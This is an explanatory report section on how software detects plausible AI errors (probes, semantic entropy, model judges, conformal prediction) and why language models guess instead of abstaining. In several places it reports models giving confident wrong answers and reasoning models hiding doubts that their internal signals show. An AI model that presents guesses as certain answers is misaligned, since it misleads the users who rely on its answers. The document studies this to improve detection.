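**Showing the source beside the output** lets reviewers find errors, but the benefit depends on how long the comparison takes. The students usually needed less than a minute to find a difference between two small pictures. Comparing a summary with a long medical record is much slower, which may be one reason clinicians who had the source still missed half the omissions. None of these studies compared the same reviewers with and without the source, so they don't show how much having the source helps.

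**Labelling the processing** is the weakest of the three on present evidence. Hofer and Böhme want users always to know when a picture has gone through a learned codec, since software can't yet reliably flag individual miscompressions. But a label on every such picture would mark good and bad ones alike, the same flaw as in the watermark Kriesel suggested for scans. The label would mean that an authentic picture may have a wrong detail, whereas an "AI-generated" label means that a picture isn't authentic. In focus groups for *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2026), people thought labels on AI-generated images could be helpful but doubted how well they would work in practice.

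The law may not require a label for compressed photographs. The EU's AI Act requires providers to put machine-readable marks in generated content, but exempts systems that do not substantially alter the input or its meaning. Hofer and Böhme point out that nobody has settled whether a codec that sometimes miscompresses qualifies.

They also propose two buttons, which they did not test. "View-as-sent" fetches a high-quality version of the picture, and "view-as-received" shows senders what the other person will see. The second looks more promising because senders know what the picture should show and may care whether it arrives intact, while recipients who see a clean picture have little reason to press the first button.

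## Can software spot believable errors?

Software can look at every output, which no person can do for long. A detector could flag the doubtful outputs so a person checks only those. Its detection rate is the share of wrong outputs it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs it flags.

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs and 100 of them are wrong. A detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% sorts them like this:

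| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Correct | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The detector is useful even though only 15% of the outputs it flags are wrong. By checking the 585 flagged outputs instead of all 10,000, a reviewer who recognises every flagged error can reduce the number of errors from 100 to ten. If reviewers caught only 49% of the flagged errors, as the programmers did with wrong assertions, about 56 errors would remain.

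How often a flag is right depends on how common errors are. The same detector's flags would be right 95% of the time if half the outputs were wrong, as in many test collections, but less than 2% of the time if only ten in 10,000 were wrong.

Most detectors give each output a score, and the user sets a cut-off above which the system flags the output or declines to answer. A lower cut-off catches more errors but raises more false alarms. Researchers summarise performance across all cut-offs with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

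A detector that only flags or passes each output, with the rates in the table, has an AUROC of 0.925. Many published detectors are nearer 0.75. If the scores of wrong and correct outputs follow bell curves of equal width, a detector at 0.75 catches only about 24 of the 100 errors at a 5% false-alarm rate. To catch 90, it has to flag about 63% of the correct outputs.

### Token probabilities

The cheapest detectors for language models use the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote. A common score is perplexity:

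perplexity = e^(−average of log p)

A model that is certain of every token has a perplexity of 1. If it writes a ten-token invoice line and gives a doubtful 8 a probability of 0.5 and every other token 0.99, the perplexity is 1.08. It would be 1.01 if the 8 were also at 0.99, so a cut-off of 1.05 would flag the line. On a page of 1,000 tokens, the same doubtful digit raises the perplexity only from 1.0101 to 1.0108, so the cut-off would miss it because perplexity averages over all the tokens. Checking for the lowest single probability would find the digit, but it would also flag harmless choices between two wordings.

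*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.76 on question answering, depending on the model, and 0.54 to 0.64 on summaries. Asking the model to state its confidence in words did worse than perplexity on question answering for all four models.

Software can't use token probabilities to detect an error to which the model assigns a high probability. If a false date appears in many of the model's training documents, the model may give it a probability of 0.99.

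### Reading a model's activations

Before it chooses a token, a language model passes the text through dozens of layers, each of which produces thousands of numbers called activations. These may hold signs of doubt that the final probabilities lack. Researchers look for them with a small classifier called a probe:

1. They collect answers that someone has labelled right or wrong.
2. They run the answers through the model and record the activations from one or more layers.
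3. They train the probe to predict the label. The simplest kind gives each activation a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of error.
4. They apply the probe to new answers.

SAPLMA, a 2023 probe that uses a model's activations, did well in tests by Li and colleagues on questions (AUROC 0.74 to 0.81) and calls to software tools (0.86 to 0.93), but less well on summaries (0.57 to 0.67). Several other methods that used activations did worse than perplexity, so access to activations doesn't guarantee a good detector.

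A probe learns from the kinds of error in its training labels and may not recognise others. It also can't separate a false belief from a true one if both produce the same pattern in the activations. Using a probe requires access to the model's internals, which ordinary customers of closed models don't have.

### Disagreement between repeated answers

A model that is guessing may guess differently next time. Farquhar et al. (2024) built a detector on this idea, semantic entropy, and published it in *Nature*. It works in three steps:

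1. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens.
2. A second program groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "1,640" and "The total is 1,640" count as one.
3. The method computes the entropy of the groups, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of the answers in each group.

If six of ten readings of an invoice give 1,640 and four give 1,840, the entropy H is 0.67. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.3 if all ten differed. Token probabilities can make different wordings of the same answer look like uncertainty, and grouping answers by meaning avoids this.

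An error that the model makes every time gets an H of 0, just like a correct answer that it gives every time. Source Library, a project that transcribes and translates old books, came across an extreme case. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite read a page from a Hebrew manuscript of the *Key of Solomon*, a book of magic, and returned 15,957 characters of mostly invented text. It was run three times and returned identical text each time. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, found fewer than 600 characters on the page, and the difference in length exposed the problem.

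The three runs were a weak test, however, because they used a temperature of 0, at which the model always picks the most probable token. At a temperature of 0.3, three runs all differed on the Hebrew pages, so properly randomised sampling would have revealed a problem. It would also have revealed one with Gemini 3 Flash, whose plausible reading of the page differed on every run even at 0. Turning on "thinking" mode, in which a model reasons before it answers, cut Flash Lite's output on that page to 573 characters.

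Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied repeated errors under fairer conditions. They asked models trivia and science questions and, for each wrong answer, randomly sampled 15 more answers to the same question. If all 15 had the same meaning as the original answer, they counted the error as self-consistent. They then tested detectors separately on self-consistent errors and on errors that varied. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models and two sets of questions.

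| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe that also reads a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Of the three detectors that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at spotting varying errors and the worst at spotting repeated ones. Its poor result on repeated errors is partly built into the test, since Tan and colleagues picked these errors for their lack of variation. Some scores are below 0.5 because correct answers sometimes vary a little, which makes them look more suspicious than the errors. The drop for probes is more informative because the selection did not guarantee it.

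Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. If this trend continues, repeated sampling will miss a growing share of the remaining errors. The largest models in the comparison date from 2024 and have 70 and 72 billion parameters.

Errors in long answers can also be harder to detect because one false claim can lead to another. Once a model has written that someone was born in the wrong city, the name of a school in that city is a natural continuation, and the model may give it a high probability. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured semantic entropy on false claims written by four Qwen3 models. It was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first in a run, and there were almost four times as many of these later claims. A cut-off chosen to catch the first false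 claim will therefore miss more of those that follow. The detector may still be useful on later claims, since the comparison leaves out correct claims, whose entropy may be lower still.

### A second model as judge

A judge is a language model that receives a question and an answer, or the full record of an agent's work, and decides whether the answer or the work contains an error. It doesn't need access to the probabilities or activations of the model it is checking, so anyone can use one.

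In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as judges on a benchmark called HaluCheck. They planted errors in encyclopedia passages, answers to questions and records of agents using tools. Guessing would score 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best judge of the factual texts, with about 85% in English and 84% in Chinese. GPT-5.4 scored 71% and 63%. Agent records were harder because a judge has to compare each step with the instructions and the results of earlier steps instead of recalling a fact. The best scores on these records were 72% in English and 65% in Chinese.

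The scores don't show when a judge was usefully cautious. An answer of "uncertain" earned half a point, so a judge that always gave it would score 50%. GPT-5 Mini scored only 65% on the English texts, but it answered "uncertain" for 56% of them and was right about 84% of the time on the rest.

Even a judge with the best of these scores would raise many false alarms. A judge that was right on 85% of wrong outputs and 85% of correct ones would flag 1,570 of the 10,000 outputs in the earlier example, and only 85 of those would be wrong. The errors in HaluCheck were artificial, although models that did well on it also tended to be better at finding natural errors. The 14 judges date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so the leading models of December 2026 may do better.

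The wording of the instructions can matter more than the choice of judge. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, had a person label 900 answers from three small models, 401 of them as wrong. They then gave seven judges the same answers, each with a short reference answer. One prompt told the judge to flag anything the reference did not support. Another told it to flag only contradictions and false specific claims. The published error counts give these rates:

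| Judge | What it had to flag | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Unsupported claims | 99% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 | False claims | 88% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Unsupported claims | 89% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | False claims | 86% | 11% |

GPT-5.4 applied the first prompt literally. If the reference was "Paris" and the answer added that Paris is on the Seine, it flagged the addition even though it was true. Flagging additions would be right for a summary, which should contain only what its source contains, but wrong for a question about the world. These judges were also given the correct answer, which someone checking a chatbot's reply usually doesn't have, so the rates are probably better than an ordinary user would get.

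### Errors that models share

A judge can't detect an error that it would have made itself. As with Schneider's paired processors, the check depends on the judge and the system it checks failing independently.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how far language models' errors are from being independent. For each pair of models, they took the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. On a leaderboard with 71 models and three wrong options per question, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random choices.

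More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This distorts the results when one model judges another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves by accepting wrong answers they shared, and underrated stronger models by marking down correct answers to questions the judges had got wrong.

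Shared errors also weaken voting among many models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but voting could not identify which one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts. Correlations between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that the paper cites as typical for human forecasters.

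Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. Llama-3.1-70B repeated Qwen2.5-14B's error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made the same error every time. The two results are compatible because Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, whereas Tan and colleagues included those that the second model answered correctly or inconsistently. Tan and colleagues also used open-ended questions, which didn't show the models a tempting wrong option.

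If a model makes 100 errors, a second model might also be wrong on 40 of those questions. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of the 40, comparing their answers exposes 76 errors and misses 24. If they instead picked at random among three wrong options, the comparison would miss about 13. A second model is therefore well worth adding, but agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources. A larger model from a different family looks like the best choice. In one set of tests by Tan and colleagues, adding such a model raised a probe's AUROC on repeated errors from 0.825 to 0.879, while adding a small model from the same family raised it only to 0.836.

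### Tests for unfamiliar inputs

Some detectors ignore the output and ask whether the input resembles the training data. The digit reader described earlier labelled a photograph of a hedge a 3, at 0.997, although the hedge lay much further from the typical 3 than a real 3 does. A test for unfamiliar inputs uses that distance:

1. It records the features of the training examples, often the activations in one layer of the network.
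2. It measures how far a new input lies from them.
3. It flags the input if the distance exceeds a limit, such as one that 95% of known good inputs stay under.

Such a test would reject the hedge. But it would pass a sharp photograph of an ordinary number plate in which the plate reader misreads a worn 8 as a 3, because nothing about that input is unusual. It also flags unfamiliar inputs that the model would have handled correctly.

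Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory described a more elaborate version in 2024 for models that predict a number. Its method, PAGER, combines an estimate of the model's uncertainty with a score for how badly a prediction fits the training data, because low uncertainty does not always mean low risk. PAGER did better than leading methods based on uncertainty alone. The laboratory planned to use it in physics simulations, where the program would switch to the slower physics code whenever PAGER flagged a prediction.

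FD-Shifts, a 2023 benchmark by Jaeger et al., gives a reason for caution about this whole family. It tested image classifiers on ordinary mistakes and on several kinds of unfamiliar input. Methods designed for one kind of failure often did poorly on others, and the best method overall was a simple baseline, the classifier's highest softmax probability. That baseline still fails badly on inputs like the hedge, so a user who expects both kinds of failure needs more than one detector.

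### Variance between reconstructed images

Repeated sampling also works for image programs that draw one of several possible originals at random. The user reconstructs the same measurement many times and maps the variance of each pixel across the results. For the smeared digit with a 60% chance of being a 6, the few pixels that distinguish a 6 from an 8 would have a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The pixels the digits share would have a variance near zero, so the map would show where the reading is in doubt.

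The map is blank wherever all the reconstructions agree, even where they are all wrong. A program that always draws the more likely digit produces no variance, even though it turns every such 8 into a 6. Repeating the reconstruction would not have exposed the false digits in Iagaru and colleagues' experiments either. In their satellite test, the candidates varied but all lacked the true details, so a map would have shown some uncertainty but not what was missing. Learned codecs have the same problem, because miscompressions can remain when the decoder's random noise changes.

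No one appears to have published a trained detector of miscompressions, so there is no detection rate or AUROC to report. Hofer and Böhme described the errors in 2024 as "difficult or impossible to detect", and the labelled examples needed to train a detector only became available in 2025, with their SCLIC dataset. A detector given only the decoded picture could probably learn to mark risky places, such as small lettering after strong compression, but it would have little basis for deciding whether a particular sharp 8 was wrong.

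### How flawed tests flattered the detectors

Published scores for hallucination detectors are often higher than those above. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.997 on the benchmark HaluEval-QA. Several re-evaluations suggest that scores this high are partly due to the tests themselves.

Researchers can mislabel correct answers when they test a detector. Many have used ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, and counted any answer scoring below 0.3 as a hallucination. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model replies "The capital of France is the city of Paris". Only one of the nine words matches, so precision is 1/9 and recall is 1. The combined score is 0.2, so the correct answer is counted as a hallucination. A detector that simply rates longer answers as more likely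 to be hallucinations will then appear to work well.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) rescored six detectors using a language model as judge instead of ROUGE. For one model, on questions taken from Google searches, the AUROC of perplexity fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, but that is relative to the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%. Semantic entropy held up best, averaging 0.71 for that model and 0.76 for another, but simple measures of answer length rivalled or beat it.

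Three people also labelled 200 of the answers. Only 40% of the answers that ROUGE counted as hallucinations were wrong, compared with 74% of those that the model judge counted as hallucinations. The researchers chose many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both figures would probably be higher on an ordinary sample.

A benchmark can also reveal the answer. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on six datasets and found that four of the datasets put both the correct and the hallucinated answer into the prompt. On HaluEval, a simple comparison of the wording reached an AUROC of 0.98 without access to the model, so a probe that scores 0.997 there may have learned to recognise a style of writing.

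The other two collections contain answers that a model wrote freely. On HaluBench, two probes trained on labelled errors reached about 0.91, while methods without such labels stayed near chance. On RAGTruth, whose answers should follow supplied documents, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

Li and colleagues got much better results with RAGTruth, where SAPLMA scored 0.70 to 0.78 and another probe reached 0.84 on one model. They had each model write its own answers and used GPT-4o mini to label them, whereas Hussain and Kantarcioglu appear to have used the collection's existing answers and expert labels. A model's activations may reveal more about its own errors than about errors in another model's text. But GPT-4o mini may have mislabelled some answers, in the way Valjakka and colleagues found with other judges, and a probe could learn its labelling patterns. Testing the probes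 on each model's own answers with expert labels would help distinguish these explanations.

Both studies needed open models, the largest of which had 72 billion parameters. The leading models of late 2026 are closed, so only their developers can test how well probes work on them.

### When is automatic detection possible?

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) asked whether better detectors could ever solve the problem completely. In their mathematical model, the detector has a list of possible worlds, each defined by the set of statements that are true in it. K is the set for the real world. G is the set of statements the language model can produce, and the model hallucinates if G contains anything outside K.

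At each step the detector receives another true statement. It can check whether a given statement belongs to G or to any of the possible worlds, and then guesses whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if its guess is correct from some point onward, however late.

Karbasi and colleagues proved that a detector can succeed for every K and every G if and only if a learner could eventually identify K from true statements alone. Results from the 1960s to the 1980s show that few collections of possible worlds meet this condition.

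Suppose, for example, that the true statements are either all the whole numbers or only those up to some unknown limit, and that the model produces every whole number. Even after a million true examples, the detector can't rule out a limit just above the largest one. If it flags the model whenever a limit remains possible, it will never stop flagging it, which is wrong if there is no limit. If it does stop, it will be wrong if there is a limit, and there may be one just above the numbers in the examples so far.

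The paper's example of an impossible case is mistaken, though the error doesn't affect the theorem. The possible worlds in the example are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. A detector can identify the right one by guessing the multiples of the smallest number it has seen. This guess becomes correct as soon as the smallest number in the right set appears.

The result changes if the detector also receives false statements labelled as false. It can then check whether the model produces any of them. If the model hallucinates, one of its false statements will eventually appear among the labelled ones, giving the detector proof. Karbasi and colleagues showed that this works for every countable collection of possible worlds, and they take it as support for training with human feedback. It also fits the HaluBench results, where only the probes trained on labelled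 errors did much better than chance.

Both theorems rest on assumptions that limit what they mean for real detectors. They assume that every statement is clearly true or false, the examples contain no mistakes, the model receives no prompts, and the detector has unlimited time and computing power. The detector also decides only whether the model ever hallucinates, and current language models almost certainly do. A user wants to know whether a particular answer is wrong. A detector that catches only some errors, like the one that caught 90 out of 100, can still help with that, and the impossibility theorem does not rule it out. The positive theorem requires a list on which every possible false statement eventually appears with the correct label, so the detector could look up any statement it had already reached on the list.

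## Can a model be made to abstain rather than guess?

A model that abstains withholds a doubtful answer instead of writing it and leaving a detector to flag it, which turns a possible silent error into a loud failure. Language models often guess even when the user asks them not to. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

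The paper, by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, attributes the errors to two stages of development. Pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text, produces them. Later tests reward guessing, so the errors persist.

### Why pretraining produces false statements

Kalai and colleagues proved that pretraining can lead to errors even if the text contains none. They compared writing with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Half the statements in this task are valid ones from the training distribution, and half are random picks from the set of possible errors, E. Any language model can do the task if a statement counts as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The model's error rate when it writes is then

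error rate ≥ 2 × (share of statements misjudged) − |V|/|E| − δ.

|V| is the number of valid statements. δ is the difference between the probability that the model and the training distribution give to all the statements the model judges valid. Pretraining tends to make δ small.

Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and each date's probability of 1/365 falls just below it. The model classifies every date as invalid, which is wrong for the true date, and the true date makes up half the test. δ is zero, so the formula gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A random date is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

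For facts with no pattern, the paper also gives a way to estimate the error rate from the training data. If 20% of the birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Facts that appear once indicate how many others are missing from the data, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

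These limits apply to models that closely imitate their training text. A program with a table of known answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. OpenAI's summary of the paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, makes the same point.

### How tests reward guessing

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce believable errors. But Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Under that scoring, guessing someone's birthday has a higher expected score than abstaining, even with a 1-in-365 chance of being right. The tenth benchmark, WildBench, may score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

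They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and scoring it as follows:

- A right answer earns 1 point.
- "I don't know" earns 0.
- A wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

If the probability of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70% it can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. At exactly 75% the two choices are equal. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would make guessing pay above 67%.)

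Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in April 2026. They tested four models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. They then added a simple check in which each model answered twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they were inconsistent. The percentages below follow from the published scores.

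| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | No answer, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The check cut wrong answers by a third to two-thirds, but it also lowered every model's accuracy. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. If scoring deducts a point for each wrong answer, the check improves all four models' scores. Most of the remaining errors are ones the model made twice, like the self-consistent errors that semantic entropy fails to detect.

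### Objections to the argument

The mathematics assumes that someone has already sorted statements into valid ones and errors. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the 2024 framework that preceded the paper, a "fact" is anything the source of the training documents can contain. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something absent from Wikipedia, even if it is true. The 2025 version can use a set of real falsehoods instead, but it doesn't provide a way to identify them.

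The rule about facts that appear once also does not explain invented book and article references, a well-known kind of hallucination. Publications are usually mentioned in many places, so the rule predicts few errors about them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks may be worse than databases at storing titles, which is plausible but is a different explanation from missing data.

*Paper close reading*, a commentary, asks whether a model can tell where its own errors are. Better scoring is of limited use if it can't. In the *Nature* experiment, the researchers also told the models the scoring rule. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but without the check all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. Stating the rule wasn't enough to correct their overconfidence, though they hadn't been trained on it.

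The claim about incentives is also partly an inference. The experiment shows that different scoring would rank the more cautious version first, but it doesn't show that developers would then build cautious models. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a model that abstains well when a test specifies a threshold may still guess in ordinary use, where users rarely state one.

### Choosing which questions to answer

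In selective prediction, a system withholds an answer if the answer's confidence score is below a cut-off. The score can come from any of the detectors described earlier. Coverage is the share of inputs the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

Suppose a program reads 100 number plates, 80 of them correctly.

| Confidence cut-off | Coverage | Wrong answers given | Risk | Right answers withheld | Score if an error costs 3 |
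|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40% | 1 | 2.5% | 41 | 36 |
| 0.80 | 60% | 3 | 5% | 23 | 48 |
| 0.60 | 80% | 9 | 11% | 9 | 44 |
| None | 100% | 20 | 20% | 0 | 20 |

Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. If the confidence scores were random, risk would stay near 20% at every cut-off. If every correct answer scored higher than every wrong one, the program could answer 80% of the plates without an error.

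The best cut-off depends on the penalty for an error. At a penalty of 3, the best cut-off is 0.80. At a penalty of 1, the scores from top to bottom are 38, 54, 62 and 60, so 0.60 is best. With no penalty, the program should always answer. A single accuracy figure describes only the bottom row of the table.

### Why calibrated confidence can still mislead

A system's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. Of all the readings with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct, and the same should hold at every other level. Similarly, it should rain on 80% of the days for which a weather forecast gives an 80% chance of rain.

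Calibration is a property of averages. Suppose the program gives 80% confidence to 50 clean plates and 50 dirty ones, and reads 48 of the clean ones and 32 of the dirty ones correctly. It is right on 80 of the 100, so its confidence is calibrated. But someone who uses it only on dirty plates gets a correct reading 64% of the time. The score is 80% for both groups, so it doesn't show which group a plate belongs to.

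Calibration also doesn't ensure that confidence scores help to find errors. A program that reads 80% of plates correctly and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but no one can use its scores to decide which plates to check. Kalai and colleagues give the more extreme example of a model that hallucinates every answer and has no calibration error because it always reports 0% confidence.

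Later training can also worsen calibration. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of possible answers with a guaranteed success rate. It doesn't require the scores to be calibrated. For a program that reads digits, the simplest version works like this:

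1. The designer sets aside labelled examples that the program did not see in training, say 99 of them.
2. For each example, the designer computes 1 minus the probability that the program gave to the correct digit. A high result means that the program did badly.
3. The designer chooses an acceptable failure rate, say 10%, and sorts the 99 results from low to high. The limit is the result in position (99 + 1) × 0.9, which is the 90th.
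4. For a new image, the program returns every digit whose own result is no higher than the limit.

If the 90th result is 0.65, the program returns every digit with a probability of at least 0.35. If it gives a smear a probability of 0.58 of being a 6 and 0.40 of being an 8, it returns both digits. A designer can treat any set that doesn't contain exactly one digit as an abstention and send the image to a person.

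The guarantee holds because, if the new image comes from the same source as the 99 examples, its result is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions when all the results are sorted together. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being within the limit, in which case the set includes the correct digit.

The same idea can decide which regions of a reconstructed picture to hide:

1. The designer reconstructs 99 pictures for which the originals are available. Each region gets a doubt score, such as its variance across repeated reconstructions.
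2. The designer compares the reconstructions with the originals and marks the regions that are wrong by more than a chosen tolerance.
3. For each picture, the designer records the lowest doubt score of any wrong region. A picture without errors counts as infinity.
4. The designer sorts these 99 values from low to high and takes the tenth as the cut-off.
5. In a new picture, the program blurs or greys out every region whose doubt score is at or above the cut-off.

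At least 90% of new pictures will then have all their wrong regions hidden. This holds even if the doubt score is bad, but a bad score hides more of the picture. If ten of the 99 pictures have a wrong region where all the reconstructions matched, the tenth value is zero and the program hides everything. In effect, the method brings back visible degradation where a generative program would have drawn sharp detail.

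### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% is an average over all cases, including easy ones, and does not apply separately to those where the program returns a single answer. Suppose the program processes 1,000 digits and returns one digit for 600 of them and two for the rest. About 100 of these outputs may lack the correct digit. If all 100 are single answers, about 17% of the answers that users see without a warning are wrong. A designer who wants to limit that error rate has to calibrate for it directly.

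The guarantee also assumes that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. Suppose the sets contain the correct digit for 95% of photographs taken by day and 70% of those taken at night. If 80% of the old examples were taken by day, the overall rate is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 90%. If the police then move the camera to a road where 80% of the photographs are taken at night, the rate falls to 75%. The program gives no warning, because it still uses the limit from the old examples. Users need fresh labelled samples to detect the change.

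This is a serious obstacle for chatbots. A developer can choose a cut-off using a set of questions with known answers, but users' questions change from week to week and may be much harder. Similarly, a conformal program would return just a 3 for the earlier photograph of a hedge, and its guarantee wouldn't apply because the examples contained no hedges.

### Training a model to abstain

Some questions have no answer, however much a model has learned. In one example from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't state the dog's weight. The benchmark's 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including some with false premises, missing details or unknown answers.

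Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and found that larger ones were hardly better at abstaining. Two models trained to reason step by step abstained when they should have 24% less often, on average, than the ordinary models they came from. They did worse even in mathematics and science, the subjects they were trained on, and often invented information missing from the question. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results don't cover the leading models of late 2026.

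The study also tested one family of models, Tülu 3, after each stage of training. Imitating good answers and learning from human preferences improved abstention on most kinds of question. The final stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct, made abstention worse. This fits the incentive argument, because an abstention counts as a failure under such a reward.

The reasoning models' working often contained doubts that were missing from their final answers, which were definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that such models have internal signs that a problem is unsolvable, but that these signs don't appear in their answers. This is encouraging because it is easier to train a model to use a signal it already has than to create a new one.

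The scoring rule can also serve as a reward in training, for example 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −3 for a wrong one. The model may then learn to abstain on every question. If it starts out right half the time and can't yet tell which answers are right, answering earns an average of 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, so abstaining is better. A trainer could start with a small penalty and raise it as the model improves. The rewards for marking doubtful words in transcriptions follow the same principle, but they let the model keep its best guess.

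A simpler method is to instruct the model not to guess. A carefully written system prompt, which a model receives before a conversation, also improved abstention on AbstentionBench. Earn Honest Dollar's *Calling the AI bluff* reports a small test from September 2026 in which systems had to extract facts from web pages that sometimes lacked them. Each page included a decoy, such as an old price in place of the current one. An instruction not to guess cut the rate of invented facts from 70.7% to 20.2%. The count fell from 14 of 36 to 1 of 36 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 30 to 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Each system had only one run, and the published rates don't show how often the instruction made systems leave out facts that were on the page.

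### How often do the models of 2026 abstain?

The most recent evidence comes from AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The original 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Models have no search tools and are told that abstaining is better than answering wrongly. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the scoring rule at t = 0.5.

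Of the first 36 models, only three scored above zero, so a program that refused every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth. Scores have since risen a lot. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, removes questions that had become too easy. The table gives approximate percentages calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Question set | Right | Wrong | Unanswered or partly right |
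|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | Original | 39 | 49 | 12 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original | 36 | 31 | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | Original | 57 | 37 | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | v1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | v1.1 | 59 | 5 | 37 |

GPT-5.5 gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 because it answered more questions correctly, not because it abstained more. Of the questions it didn't answer correctly, it answered about 86% wrongly instead of abstaining, compared with 81% for GPT-5. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the figure was only 11%. This shows that a leading model can abstain often and still answer most questions correctly, though the scores don't show which training method produced this behavior.

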